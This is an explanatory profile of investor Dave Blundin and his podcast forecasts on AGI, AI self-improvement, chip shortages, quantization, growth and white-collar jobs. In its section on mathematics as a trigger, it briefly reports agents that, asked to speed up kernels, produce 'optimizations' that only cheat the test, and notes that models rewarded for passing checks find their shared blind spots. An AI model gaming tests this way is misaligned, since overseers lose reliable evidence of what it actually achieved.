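# Dave Blundin on AGI timelines and abundance economics

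## Who is Dave Blundin, and how does he invest in AI?

Dave Blundin is a technology entrepreneur and venture capitalist in Cambridge, Massachusetts. He runs the investment firm Link Ventures, chairs the online insurance marketplace EverQuote, and co-hosts *Moonshots*, a technology podcast led by the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis. On the show he talks mostly about how artificial intelligence will affect companies, jobs and markets over the next few years. He thinks the change will be larger than most people expect and that they should act on it now. He also invests in the kind of company he expects to benefit, so his career and holdings affect how much weight his forecasts deserve.

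### Career

EverQuote's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Stockholders* (2026) is the most reliable source for Blundin's dates, because the company is legally responsible for the filing's accuracy under securities law. Blundin earned a bachelor's degree in computer science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where he studied AI in 1984, according to VentureFizz's *Episode 374*, the notes to a podcast interview with him. He wrote his thesis at MIT's AI laboratory on simulating neural networks on a Connection Machine, a 1980s computer with thousands of small processors working at once. A neural network is a program that learns from examples by adjusting a large set of numbers, and today's leading AI systems are all neural networks.

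Before 1997 he was president and chief executive of Cirrus Recognition Systems, which the filing calls "one of the first commercially successful machine-learning companies". Zonebourse's directory entry, *David Blundin*, lists him there from 1991 to 1996. His best-known technical claim is from 1992, when, according to the website of his own firm, Link Ventures, he pioneered quantized neural networks on custom hardware at the company Scan-Optics. Link Ventures also calls him the "godfather of quantization". Quantization means storing a neural network's numbers with fewer bits, so that the network needs less memory, energy and hardware. Cutting a number from 16 bits to 4, for instance, saves three quarters of the space but introduces some rounding error.

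The evidence for the title comes from his firm. VentureFizz repeats the 1992 date, but in notes promoting an interview with him. The biography in the EverQuote filing doesn't mention Scan-Optics. He plausibly compressed networks in 1992, when hardware limits gave engineers reason to try. Showing that he was first, or that later researchers drew on his work, would require evidence from someone outside the firm.

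In 1997 Blundin founded DataSage, which used neural networks to analyse data for online marketing and other uses. It had about 100 employees, and customers that included Amazon and Sears, when the software company Vignette agreed to buy it in January 2000 for roughly 3.16 million Vignette shares. News reports valued the deal differently because Vignette's share price rose that day. A Bloomberg story in Deseret News, *Vignette to acquire DataSage for $553.6M in stock*, gave a figure that matches the price before trading, about $175.19 a share. Internet News' *Vignette Acquires DataSage* (2000) put the deal at about $577 million, which implies about $182.60 a share, and the stock passed $183 that morning. VentureFizz's figure of "over $1B in today's dollars" is the same deal adjusted for inflation. Because Vignette paid in shares, what the sellers made depended on when they sold, and the Nasdaq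 peaked two months later.

Blundin stayed at Vignette as chief technologist until 2002. From 2001 to 2008 he also ran Vestmark, which he still chairs. Link Ventures says Vestmark manages over $2 trillion in US assets. The filing describes Vestmark as a supplier of portfolio-management tools, so the money probably belongs to clients who manage it with Vestmark's software. In June 2005 he co-founded Cogo Labs, a start-up incubator that his newest official biography calls Link Studio. He has been managing partner of Link Ventures since January 2006. He also co-founded EverQuote, which connects insurance shoppers with insurers, and has been its chairman since August 2008. EverQuote went public in June 2018 and had $692.5 million in revenue in 2025.

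Directories give different dates. Zonebourse lists him as founding DataSage in 1996, Cogo Labs in 2006 and EverQuote in 2011, and The Org's *David Blundin* dates the start of his EverQuote role to January 2011. Bloomberg's story from 2000 matches the filing on DataSage, which is a reason to trust the filing on the other companies.

Link Ventures also says that he has co-founded 23 companies, at least five of which reached valuations of $100 million or more. XPRIZE's *Dave Blundin* gives the same count in nearly the same words, so it isn't independent confirmation. The filing lists at least ten companies since 2002 besides Vestmark, and adding Vestmark and DataSage makes at least twelve. The figure of 23 may well be right, since an incubator produces many small companies, but it comes from Blundin and his firm.

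Link Ventures lists him as an instructor of the MIT course "AI for Impact: Venture Studio", which has about 100 students, and as a director of XPRIZE, the foundation Diamandis started to run prize competitions for hard technical problems. According to Zonebourse, he has been on XPRIZE's "Innovation Board" since 2016.

### The podcast and its vocabulary

Blundin was a regular on *Moonshots* by May 2025. In episode 173, from that month, Diamandis introduced him as one of his "Moonshot mates" in the show's weekly news edition, "WTF just happened in tech". Moonshots Podcast's *moonshots ep173 ai reset search jobs transcript* (2025) shows the format. For about an hour and a half, Diamandis puts up slides of the week's news, reads out the headlines and asks the others to react. Co-hosts choose some of the slides, and guests sometimes join. The guest that week was Anish Acharya, a partner at the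 venture firm Andreessen Horowitz. The transcript lacks speaker labels and spells Blundin's name "Dave Blondon", so readers have to work out who is speaking from who answers whom.

Diamandis holds degrees from MIT and Harvard and has been involved in more than 20 companies. He founded Singularity University, which advises leaders on new technology. Salim Ismail, the other co-host in May 2025, wrote *Exponential Organizations*, a management book. Alexander Wissner-Gross, a regular by October 2025, is a computer scientist with a Harvard doctorate in physics who has founded, advised or invested in more than 35 companies.

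The hosts' favourite word is "abundance", which refers to the view, popularised by Diamandis, that technology will make goods and services cheap enough for everyone. They also constantly discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that far exceeds human ability in most fields.

Speakers on the Moonshots Podcast disagree about whether AGI exists yet. The podcast's *moonshots ep202 nvidia chip robotics agi 2026 transcript* (2025) records an October episode that Blundin missed. In it, Ismail complained that AGI had 14 definitions and no test. Diamandis declared that AGI had already arrived, and added that Wissner-Gross thought it had been around for at least five years. Any AGI date given on the show therefore depends on the speaker's definition.

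### Why he tells founders not to worry about moats

In episode 173 (May 2025), Diamandis asked what protects an AI start-up from being copied if software agents can build a product in days. Investors call this protection a moat, and Blundin said he liked the idea of not worrying about it. His example was Midjourney, an image generator that he said had reached hundreds of millions of dollars in high-margin revenue. He argued that AI has made code cheap to write, so a company like this needs little capital, earns money early and can look for a lasting defence while it is already profitable. He saw "no downside" to this approach, because even if the company then has to change direction, technology companies have to do that anyway.

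He also thinks the field is far from crowded, telling Acharya that the number of opportunities "way outstrips the number of teams". Acharya had pointed out that image generators were diverging in style, with Krea and Ideogram serving designers whom Midjourney's look did not suit. Blundin extended this point, saying that a difference in taste alone can open a market and that a consumer product can sell worldwide from its first day. He imagined 30 to 50 million subscribers, a small fraction of the world's eight billion people, paying $10 or $20 a month, which would bring in between $3.6 billion and $12 billion a year.

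The argument is encouraging for founders, and parts of it are sound. Low building costs reduce the loss from a failed attempt. But they help imitators as much as founders, so early profits may last only until others copy the product. Midjourney was also picked as an example after it had succeeded, and its accounts contain no information about the image generators that spent their money and closed. Although 30 million subscribers is a tiny share of humanity, it is an enormous number for a start-up.

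Acharya gave a more nuanced answer to the same question. He thought that network effects, where each new user makes a product more useful to the others, were "as good as gold". He considered a company's defences at risk if it merely holds a customer's records or connects the customer's other programs. If he is right, founders still need moats but can no longer rely on some of the old ones.

Blundin himself worried about start-ups that build on AI labs' models. In the early days of the personal computer, he said in the same episode, independent firms wrote applications for Microsoft's system until Microsoft decided to sell its own spreadsheets and word processors, at the expense of the spreadsheet maker Lotus. A start-up built on a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, likewise depends on a heavily funded lab that may decide to enter its market. He advised founders to predict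 what the lab will include in its own subscription of $200 or so a month and to build outside that, though "not too far outside".

Acharya replied that he had worried more in the months after November 2022, when OpenAI looked like the only supplier and could have raised its prices until it took all the profit. Rival labs and open-source models had since given developers a choice. This addresses the price problem but not the Lotus problem, because a choice of suppliers does little for a company if all of them decide to bundle a version of its product. The Lotus problem also weakens the claim that there is no downside, since a start-up can be profitable within a year and still lose its market to its supplier in the next.

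Blundin prefers companies that can turn a profit early, and his firm, Link Ventures, presents itself the same way. XPRIZE describes it as looking for internet and technology companies with "a capital-efficient road to profitability". He also favors best friends as co-founders. VentureFizz's interview with him includes a chapter on "The Best Friend Method for Investing", and he made the case for such teams on another podcast in October 2025. In episode 173, Acharya described a start-up whose founders lived in one house with all their engineers and worked seven days a week. A host, evidently Blundin, replied that "we" had just bought an apartment building beside MIT, with six units and 24 beds, "for exactly this reason".

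One of the hosts also suggested to Acharya that AI could now do most of the engineering co-founder's job, which would leave vision as the scarce part. Acharya disagreed, saying he was seeing technical founders win more often than they had in 10 or 15 years because so much of the work at the edge of the technology was still beyond AI. That was in May 2025, and coding agents have improved a great deal since.

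Blundin's boldest forecast about start-ups is known only from a second-hand summary. According to RDCO, which publishes notes on the show, he predicted in episode 217 (December 2025) that a three- or four-letter acronym nobody yet knew would make some young people billionaires in 2026. He also predicted that quantization would let models grow a hundredfold. His precedent for the acronym was RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. RDCO names "Brendan Gourmet" as someone who became a billionaire through RLHF, most likely a transcription error for Brendan Foody of Mercor, a company that recruits experts to help train AI and in which Link Ventures has invested. It is reasonable to expect new training methods to create sudden demand for new suppliers, but the prediction is hard to score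 because almost any AI fortune made in 2026 could be linked to some acronym afterwards.

### Scarce chips and the question of a bubble

Blundin expects computing power to run short. In episode 173 (May 2025), he said that chips would be "unbelievably constrained" for at least three or four years, and maybe forever. He reasoned that an AI product that speaks and shows pictures can occupy one, two or four graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that run most AI) for a single customer, who will find it worth the price. He put that year's global production at 20 million new GPUs, which he thought was too few even for call centres.

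He saw an underlying shortage of fabs, the factories that make chips. A fab normally costs $20 billion to $40 billion, but the speaker, evidently still Blundin, hoped new designs would cost about $4 billion. He said a country could start with older, coarser chips, sell all of them even though they would be nowhere near competitive, and refine the process later while reusing most of the machinery. Near the end of the episode, a host who is probably Blundin described a weekend with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Each task took up a row on the screen, and he immediately wanted a thousand rows. He said people can think of work for agents so fast that "we're all going to be fighting" for the computing power to run them.

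Earlier in the episode, during the discussion of India's chip plans, Blundin had described who would win such a fight. He argued that while chips are scarce, those with the most valuable uses for them will buy out the data centres. Richer economies can bid more, so the United States and China could leave people in India or Ethiopia without access for years, and a country that falls far behind can no longer afford to catch up. Blundin was describing the concentration of computing power among nations, while the remark about capital came from Diamandis. In episode 202 (October 2025), Diamandis said more than a billion dollars a day was going into AI, with "a great sucking sound" that drew money out of every other field. Blundin's bidding argument applies equally to companies, since the labs that raise the most money can outbid everyone else for chips.

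He repeated the warning in October 2025. Next Big Idea Club's *The Future Is Going to Be Great* (2025), the notes to an interview, quotes him saying the chip shortage "is going to be incredibly bad".

He has been largely right so far, although he talked about GPUs and fabs, and the clearest shortage in late 2026 is in memory chips. Android Authority's "New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027" (December 2026) gives figures from the market researcher IDC. Supply agreements and locked-in AI orders take about half of available memory capacity. IDC expects the average smartphone to cost about 29% more in 2026 than in 2025, and shipments of phones and PCs to fall by about 14%. It also expects about 180 million phones priced under $200 in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025. The bidding he described is affecting households, as AI companies outbid phone makers for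 memory and buyers of the cheapest phones lose most. It is too early to judge his longer claim, because the three or four years he gave run to 2028 or 2029.

The same October 2025 interview had a chapter headed "Are we in an AI bubble?", and Next Big Idea Club reported his overall view that AI is "under-hyped". He meant the technology, which he expected to change the world within a couple of years more than anything in history. But a bubble depends on prices, and investors can overpay for a technology that changes the world. The internet changed the world, yet people who bought internet shares in early 2000, when Vignette was paying for DataSage with its own stock, still lost heavily.

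AI shares fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. On November 5 the Nasdaq Composite dropped 5.5%, to about 12% below its October record ("AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...", The Next Web, November 2026). Reuters reported that investors were worried about financing, returns on AI spending and political resistance to data centres ("Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year", November 2026). The PHLX index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November ("Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month...", 24/7 Wall St., December 2026).

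Chip shares fell even though chips were scarce, so someone who accepted Blundin's view of the shortage and bought the sector in early October would have lost money by December. The loss shows that the "under-hyped" label is little help to an investor deciding what price to pay. A fall of this size doesn't settle whether there was a bubble, and it doesn't affect his claim about the technology.

### Financial interests

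Blundin's largest disclosed interest, in EverQuote, has little to do with his forecasts. Through Link Ventures and related entities, he controls 57.1% of the company's votes with about 19% of its shares, because one class of stock carries ten votes a share. EverQuote paid Link Ventures and its affiliates about $40.0 million in 2025 for marketing and data services, on terms it considers no worse than an outsider would have offered. It paid them about $12.3 million in 2024, according to Fintool's *David Blundin*, a summary of the previous filing.

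His AI holdings are more directly relevant to what he says. He is founder and general partner of Exponential Ventures (XPV), which backs founders who use AI on large social problems, and the *Moonshots* show notes promote a fund he has with Diamandis. The Link Ventures team page includes biographies of Diamandis and Wissner-Gross, so two of the people who might challenge him on air have ties to his firm. The page also includes Erik Brynjolfsson, a Stanford economist who studies how information technology affects productivity. Link Ventures lists Mercor among the deals that one of its managing directors led. The Org lists Blundin as an investor in and adviser to Liquid AI, which develops AI models, since October 2023. The show notes also mention Blitzy, which makes AI software for writing code.

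When Blundin tells listeners that there are more opportunities than teams to pursue them, he is also recruiting. An early-stage venture firm does better when more people start companies and come to it first. His habit of buying beds for founders suggests that he also believes the claim.

The clearest overlap between Blundin's forecasts and his investments is Intel, which has chip factories, or fabs, in the United States. In episode 202 (October 2025), with Intel's shares at a high, a host who is evidently Diamandis reminded the audience that he and "Dave" had talked about buying Intel options over the previous three months, and told those who had joined them that it had been "a good call". Blundin had been saying since May that the world needed more fabs, and by the autumn he apparently stood to profit if investors agreed, since options gain sharply when the share price moves the right way.

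## When does he expect AGI, and what is his argument?

Blundin doesn't appear to have named a year for AGI or superintelligence. He says the change is close or has started, and his argument is that AI can begin to improve itself long before it matches people at everything. This argument is more useful than his loose dates because events in 2026 tested parts of it.

### His dated remarks

In October 2025 he told Next Big Idea Club that AI would change the world within the next couple of years. Taken literally, that means by October 2027, but he was talking about AI's effects and gave no criteria for judging whether the prediction came true. The same month he took part in episode 201 of *Moonshots*. According to the summary of Moonshots' *The Singularity is Here* (2025), the hosts argued that the singularity, their word for a period in which AI-driven change happens faster than people can follow,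 was already under way. That was the hosts' joint position, so it is weak evidence of Blundin's own view.

In episode 221 of Moonshots, *The 2026 Timeline* (January 2026), Blundin revealed why he avoids the AGI question. He and Diamandis had just interviewed Elon Musk, who expected AGI that year, and Diamandis asked whether the term even mattered. Blundin replied that people who use AI know "exactly what it can and can't do", while the people debating definitions have missed out. He was spending seven or eight hours a day with agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, and had about 50 of them running.

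Heavy use of AI is a poor substitute for a definition of AGI, though his position is understandable. He learns a lot about the tasks he gives his agents, but that tells him little about tasks he never tries. Because he won't define AGI, his forecast also can't be proven wrong.

He was more specific in that episode about the pace of change, which he described as a steady exponential trend with a cycle on top of it. The cycle makes some years "boring as hell", and he gave 2001 and 2002 as examples. He thought both the trend and the cycle were rising in early 2026. If he is right about the cycle, a date predicted from the trend alone could be wrong by several years.

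Later in January, when the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil was the guest, Blundin said he was waiting for an AI to call him and announce that it was working on its own project that day, according to RDCO. He may have been joking, but this is the closest he has come to offering a personal test of AGI, and it tests initiative more than skill.

In February he discussed self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. The transcript of episode 232, Moonshots' *Ben Horowitz* (2026), doesn't name the speakers, and the page lists the panellist as "Dave Asprey", but one speaker must be Blundin because he mentions the previous day's EverQuote board meeting. He said AI was already improving the algorithms that determine how fast a finished model runs, a process "clearly well underway". A faster model can do more reasoning in the same time, which usually means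 better answers. He left open whether this gain would let AI improve the next part of the algorithm, and then the next, but said that if it did, "we've already hit the flashpoint".

Two bolder claims from that episode may not be Blundin's. One speaker said that self-improvement "happened a while ago", and another predicted that within two years AI would make a discovery as important as relativity.

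By April he no longer treated self-improvement as an "if". In episode 248 (Moonshots, 2026), a host who is evidently Blundin said "the self-improvement cycle is in full swing" to explain why American labs had stopped publishing papers and turned their research budgets inward. The labs' secrecy is weak evidence of self-improvement, since they might also keep their work private to protect their profits or, as he said himself, out of fear of what strong models could do in the wrong hands.

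The episodes of late summer 2026 covered earlier dates from other people. Listings in Moonshots' *Frontier Labs Want to Slow Down, OpenAI Delays Its 2026 IPO* (2026) mention, for an episode recorded on September 1, a four-month AGI timeline from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, which would end around the new year. A week later the hosts discussed a claim by Jensen Huang, the head of the chip designer Nvidia, that AGI had arrived.

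### The dates of Kurzweil and the co-hosts

Kurzweil has predicted since 1989 that AGI will arrive in 2029. By AGI he means an AI with expert ability in thousands of fields that can also combine insights across them, which is a stricter standard than most. He puts the singularity at 2045 and defines it as people becoming 1,000 times more intelligent by merging with AI. RDCO notes that 2029 now seems "overly conservative" and that some people predict 2027.

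Wissner-Gross argued in episode 221 that general intelligence arrived long ago. He would rather discuss benchmarks, the standard tests that anyone can use to compare models. Diamandis declared AGI already here in October 2025, in the episode of Moonshots (2025) that Blundin missed. In February, however, a host who is evidently Diamandis said his own sign of AGI's arrival would be an AI phoning him. Ismail still thinks the term has no agreed meaning, and on his view there may never be a single date for AGI's arrival. In January he called AI "complementary" to human intelligence, and he distinguished finding patterns in data from collective intelligence, evolution, movement in the physical world and awareness.

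Blundin said in January that he completely agreed with Wissner-Gross, who had just joked that arguments over the definition of AGI distract everyone while AI advances regardless. That doesn't commit him to the view that AGI arrived years ago. Much of the spread in these dates comes from how people define AGI, so someone who dates it to 2020 and someone who dates it to 2029 could agree about every test result so far.

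### Why he thinks mathematics is the trigger

Blundin set out his argument in episode 253, in spring 2026. He argued that the ability to do hard mathematics triggers AI self-improvement, and that writing well and being funny, which people tend to judge AI by, don't matter much for it.

He then described AI research as repeatedly trying out algorithms and parameters. In his account, this is closer to evolution than to writing a book, because it needs only variation and a way of keeping what works, not coherence from beginning to end. A model can make a billion attempts and select the best, so it doesn't have to match a human researcher on any one of them.

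A speaker in Moonshots' February episode, very likely Blundin, gave a concrete example. A researcher asks the AI to run 500 tests and report which hyperparameters (settings chosen before training, such as how quickly the network adjusts) or network layout worked best. The researcher's AI then adopts the best result, "and now you have a smarter AI", which runs the next batch. He called this "litanies of experiments" and said it was nothing like discovering relativity.

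If this is right, the date of AGI matters less than people assume, because a system well short of AGI could still set off rapid progress. That would explain his impatience with the question.

Much of this is true. Sebastian Raschka, an independent AI researcher, makes a related point about training in TWIML AI's *AI Trends 2026* (2026). Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards has become central to progress in mathematics and coding, where a computer can easily tell right from wrong. In this method, a program checks each answer, and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. Raschka also discusses where such methods still fall short.

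The weak point in Blundin's version is the "select" step. Suppose one draft in a million beats the human's, so a billion drafts contain about 1,000 winners. If the selector catches every winner but wrongly passes 0.1% of the rest, it also lets through about a million losing drafts, and only about one in a thousand of the drafts that pass is a winner. Writing more drafts doesn't improve that ratio, because the winners and the false passes increase in proportion.

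Adding checks helps only when they make different mistakes. In that case, a second check with the same error rate would cut the million false passes to 1,000, and a third would leave about one. If the checks miss the same errors, the same bad drafts pass every time, and a model rewarded for passing will tend to find those errors. *Special topics in Kernels, RL, Reward Hacking in Agents* (Han, 2026) covers an example in which agents asked to speed up kernels, the small programs that do a model's arithmetic on a chip, sometimes produce "optimizations" that only cheat the test. Making models run faster is the kind of self-improvement that Blundin considered furthest along.

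He could reply that evolution tolerates mistakes, since a change that looked good once must keep working in later rounds. I find that convincing for something like speed, provided the later measurements are accurate.

Testing also takes much more computing power than drafting. If each test took one GPU for one hour, a billion tests would occupy about 114,000 GPUs for a year. If each took 1,000 GPU-hours, they would need about 114 million GPUs, more than five times the annual world production that Blundin quoted in May 2025. His February figure of 500 tests is much closer to what a researcher can run. The argument holds best where checking is reliable and takes little computing power, as with formal proofs, which a computer can verify line by line.

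Even a perfect selector wouldn't guarantee runaway progress. If each round of self-improvement yields half the gain of the round before, all the later rounds together add only as much as the first. Progress runs away only if the gains stay level or grow from round to round, and Blundin left open in February whether they will. Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, doubts that they will. In a July 2026 interview published by Wiblin (2026), he said that self-improvement probably won't cause an intelligence explosion and that AGI could easily be more than a decade away.

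### The hundredfold forecast

According to RDCO's summary, Blundin predicted in December 2025 that quantization would let models grow a hundredfold in 2026. He reasoned that export restrictions had left China short of chips, pushing its researchers towards 4-bit and ternary numbers and custom chips to handle them. He expected American labs to benefit too, because China publishes this research openly.

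A 4-bit number can take 16 values. A ternary number can take three (minus one, zero and one), which is about 1.58 bits. The table gives the memory needed to store a model of a trillion numbers.

| Bits per number | Memory | Saving against 16 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,000 GB | none |
| 8 | 1,000 GB | 2 times |
| 4 | 500 GB | 4 times |
| 1.58 (ternary) | about 200 GB | about 10 times |
| 0.16 | 20 GB | 100 times |

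The last row shows what a hundredfold saving from smaller numbers alone would require. Quantization can't achieve that, because a number stored separately needs at least one bit to take even two values. A lab that already uses 8-bit numbers would gain only about a factor of five by switching to ternary ones. Training is harder to compress than everyday use, because each training step changes the numbers by tiny amounts that a coarse format rounds away. Engineers therefore usually keep a more precise copy during training.

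RDCO doesn't record what the 100 was supposed to measure. If Blundin meant energy or speed, the forecast is less far-fetched. A chip built for ternary numbers could save more in arithmetic than in memory, because multiplying by minus one, zero or one requires only a change of sign or a skip. He may also have been counting several improvements together. Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, argues in Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis* that designing models, kernels and chips together turns "a 2x here and a 2x there into 100x". Reaching 100x takes nearly seven doublings, and going from 16 bits to 4 supplies two.

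Similar figures had already come up on the show. In October 2025 Emad Mostaque, a frequent guest, told Moonshots that he expected algorithms to become 100 to 200 times more efficient. In August 2026 the hosts discussed "China's 100x cheaper AI models", according to Moonshots' listings. A hundredfold fall in price wouldn't confirm Blundin's forecast, though, since prices also depend on model design, chips and how much profit the seller will give up. A low price also doesn't show how much quality a model lost in compression. Han points out that a model's apparent capability depends partly on the precision of its numbers, so a fair comparison has to test the compressed version.

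The forecast was right about the direction of research, but its number can't be checked. Wissner-Gross made a better forecast in the same episode because anyone could check it. He predicted that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2026, either Navier-Stokes or the Riemann hypothesis.

### Mathematics and AI research in 2026

Wissner-Gross was right. According to Moonshots' listings, the hosts discussed OpenAI's solution of Navier-Stokes in September. Solving such a major problem is strong evidence that AI now has the ability Blundin considers the trigger.

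The year's mathematical results fit Blundin's analogy to evolution less well. In May an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős about points in the plane. The notes to ASI Pill's *Alex Wissner-Gross x Dave Blundin* (2026), a conversation between the two, attribute the result to "genuine creativity" and not brute force. Models that guess well need far fewer than a billion attempts, which supports Blundin's conclusion but weakens his analogy.

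If hard mathematics is the trigger, AI research should now be running largely by itself. Whether it is depends on what counts as self-improvement. In Moonshots' February episode, Horowitz distinguished self-improvement with a human in the loop from self-improvement without one. Wissner-Gross thought the line was blurry, because the human often just presses "approve" over and over.

Blundin's "full swing" is a reasonable description if people are still involved. In June, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic reported that Claude, the company's AI model, wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase. Fortune (2026) reported that engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. That increase doesn't mean they made eight times as much progress, and Favaro and Clark said that AI was not yet building its own successors autonomously. They warned that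 this could happen within two years, according to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026).

A later statement from industry leaders, which the law firm Paul Weiss identifies as "Pacing the Frontier", was similarly cautious. According to the text Clark published, the leading companies believe they "could be close to automating AI research", and it is hard to predict how much this will speed up progress.

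In "Research acceleration: The jagged frontier" (November 2026), OpenAI estimates that its agents, working alone, finished 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That result supports Blundin against anyone who thought these systems couldn't do AI research. But the agents fell short on more than half of the tasks in the same year that OpenAI solved Navier-Stokes, so great mathematical ability hasn't yet been enough to fully automate AI research.

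## What does he expect AI to do to growth and jobs?

Blundin expects AI to greatly speed up economic growth and to displace many office workers from their current jobs. He treats the growth as plainly good and the job losses as an emergency that employers are failing to plan for. Employment figures from 2026 show much less disruption than he predicted for that year, and it has mainly affected young people.

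### Who gains from abundance

In episode 173 of Moonshots (May 2025), Blundin described driving from Vermont to Boston with his mother, who was in her mid-80s and had never talked to an AI. He put ChatGPT's voice mode on the car stereo. She asked it about her home town in Ohio and what had happened to the cheese factory her father owned, and she wouldn't believe that the voice was synthetic. Blundin said that abundance has always meant including everybody, but that the internet had "largely bypassed" people over a certain age.

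Acharya, the guest, agreed that older people would gain more than most, because they can talk to AI instead of learning an interface. He had invested in an AI nurse that phones patients the night before surgery to go through a checklist, and again afterwards to make sure they are taking their medicine.

Speech removes a barrier, so this is a good example of who might benefit. But a helpful voice in the car is a small part of what the hosts mean by abundance, which also covers houses, cars and robots. Blundin changed his mind about those around the start of 2026. In episode 221 of Moonshots (January 2026), he said he had thought of "a mansion for everybody in the world" as a distant prospect. A dinner with Rodney Brooks, a founder of the robot maker iRobot, had not changed that view. Brooks was gloomy about robotics, and iRobot went bankrupt a couple of weeks later.

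Blundin toured Tesla's Gigafactory, which turns scrap aluminium into finished cars. He learned that machines already do almost all the work of building Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot. People mostly operate the controls and free machines that jam, and he thought an Optimus could do that too. After the tour, he expected robots and houses for everyone much sooner than he had two or three weeks earlier.

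That is a big change of mind to base on one factory visit. People may still be clearing the jams because every jam is a little different, so the last step could be the hardest to automate. And a car plant is a poor guide to housing, where much of the cost can be land and permission to build.

Some of his other remarks fit badly with abundance for everyone. He had already warned that rich countries would outbid poor ones for computing power. In February 2026 he apparently described a similar divide between the seven big technology companies in the S&P 500 index and the other 493, saying "You're either in or out." The page for *The AI CEO Arrives* (2026), episode 230 of the podcast, attributes the remark to "Dave Asprey", again evidently Blundin. People without shares in the seven could still gain from lower prices, but on this view most of the new wealth would go to the shareholders.

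### Growth, and what GDP misses

Two growth forecasts by Musk came up on the show in January 2026. He had written that double-digit growth would arrive within 12 to 18 months, and that triple-digit growth should follow within five years if "applied intelligence" was a good proxy for growth. Blundin said in episode 221 that he knew of nobody else who would say this publicly, but that he hadn't seen Musk be wrong yet and had "better take this seriously". Diamandis, a friend of Musk's for more than 20 years, thought Musk was always right about the direction but wrong about the timing, as with self-driving cars.

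The other forecast came from Cathie Wood, who runs the investment firm ARK Invest. Metatrends' *Big Ideas 2026*, from Diamandis's newsletter, puts it at 7% growth in world output, after inflation, by 2030. ARK expects five technologies to combine: robotics, energy storage, AI, blockchain and the large-scale reading of genes and other biological data. Blundin's recorded contribution to the discussion was about Davos, the annual meeting of business and political leaders. He said 80% of the bankers and politicians there didn't believe AI would lift growth above 3%, according to a summary of episode 226 of Moonshots (2026).

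The difference between these rates is easy to underestimate because growth compounds.

| Annual growth | Where the figure comes from | Time to double | Size after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | ARK's estimate for 1500–1900 | about 116 years | 1.06 times |
| 3% | ARK's estimate for 1900–2025 | about 23 years | 1.3 times |
| 7% | Wood's forecast for 2030 | about 10 years | 2 times |
| 10% | the least that Musk's "double-digit" could mean | about 7 years | 2.6 times |
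| 100% | the least that his "triple-digit" could mean | 1 year | 1,024 times |

Wood's forecast would be extraordinary by historical standards, but one can picture such an economy. The last row is hard to take seriously as anything more than a brief spurt. Musk's first deadline falls in the first half of 2027, so it is too early to judge. Diamandis's newsletter also credits him with predicting "5x GDP growth in two years", which could mean growth of 15%, five times today's 3% and in line with his post, or an economy five times as large, which would require growth of about 124% a year.

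Blundin's own contribution was to argue that growth is desirable. When the others discussed how disruptive such growth might be, he compared them to children's soccer coaches who begin to wonder whether scoring is the goal. Growth is the goal, he said, and "a pure good", though creating utopia "takes other things too". Diamandis objected that growth on this scale would come from taking people out of the work altogether, and that many of them would be left behind. Blundin said he agreed, and turned to how to measure the benefit to people.

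Blundin considers gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of everything a country produces, "fatally flawed" for this purpose. Ismail had given the example of breast cancer, which he said costs about half a million dollars a patient to treat, so a cure would reduce GDP. Blundin said a government can save a life for about $6 million by putting guardrails on dangerous bends, and should compare spending on AI and data centres with that. He thought it "totally obvious" that the world was investing too little in AI. If a cure for cancer shows up as a loss, officials will conclude that the money was wasted and misdirect later spending.

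He is right that GDP misses most of the value of a cure, since it doesn't count the extra years of life. The claim that GDP would fall is weaker. Insurers and patients would spend the savings on something else, and doctors and nurses would treat other illnesses, so any fall should last only until they adjust. Ismail argues more broadly that technology shrinks GDP by lowering prices, but nominal GDP can fall while real GDP rises. Wissner-Gross drew this distinction in the same discussion, and Wood's 7% refers to real GDP. If AI halves the price of a service and people buy 50% more of it, spending on it falls by a quarter, which lowers nominal GDP, but real output rises by half.

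Blundin's guardrail example also weakens his argument, because an official who compares road safety with medical research by the cost of saving a life is already using a measure other than GDP. AI could be judged by the same measure, but someone would have to estimate how many lives a data centre saves. Blundin, who invests in AI companies, offered no estimate. He liked Wissner-Gross's "future freedom of action", roughly the range of options that remain open to someone, as a replacement for GDP. He admitted that it would be hard to turn into a single number that a politician could act on.

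### "The end of white-collar work"

The montage that opens Episode 173 joins two remarks so that they sound like one person's forecast. The first is "2029 to 2031, the end of white collar work", and the second is that this leaves people only a couple of years to remap their careers. In the full transcript, the dates come from a speculative "history of the future" that a host, evidently Diamandis, was reading from a slide. He said he couldn't think of a job that AI would be unable to do by then. The remark about careers comes from the reply, which is probably Blundin's.

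In that reply he accepted the slide's end point and moved it forward, to 2028 or 2029. He said it was driving him "nuts" that people would treat it as a distant event when the path there was "pretty much a straight line". He expected job dislocation in 2026 and 2027 "like nothing we've ever seen". He had been telling chief executives to turn every white-collar employee into an AI user immediately, with formal courses and time off to learn. Otherwise, he argued, they were condemning their staff to be "sitting ducks", because people who had spent 20 years planning one career couldn't plan another in two.

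The same speaker, apparently, called it an excuse when companies cited regulation, data leaks or AI's tendency to make things up as reasons not to adopt it. Some of these reasons are good, though. A bank that gives customers' records to an unapproved system may be breaking the law, and an insurer is responsible for a wrong decision whether a person or an AI made it. Obstacles like these account for much of the gap between what AI can do and what employers use it for.

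### The singularity sprint

By June 2025, according to a summary of Moonshots episode 176, *AI Experts Debate AI Job Loss, The End of Privacy*, Blundin had introduced the term "singularity sprint" for an anxious rush to launch ventures before AI erodes the value of human effort. The idea follows from his view that start-up opportunities outnumber teams today, but that AI will soon be able to take most of those opportunities without a team, so founders should start now.

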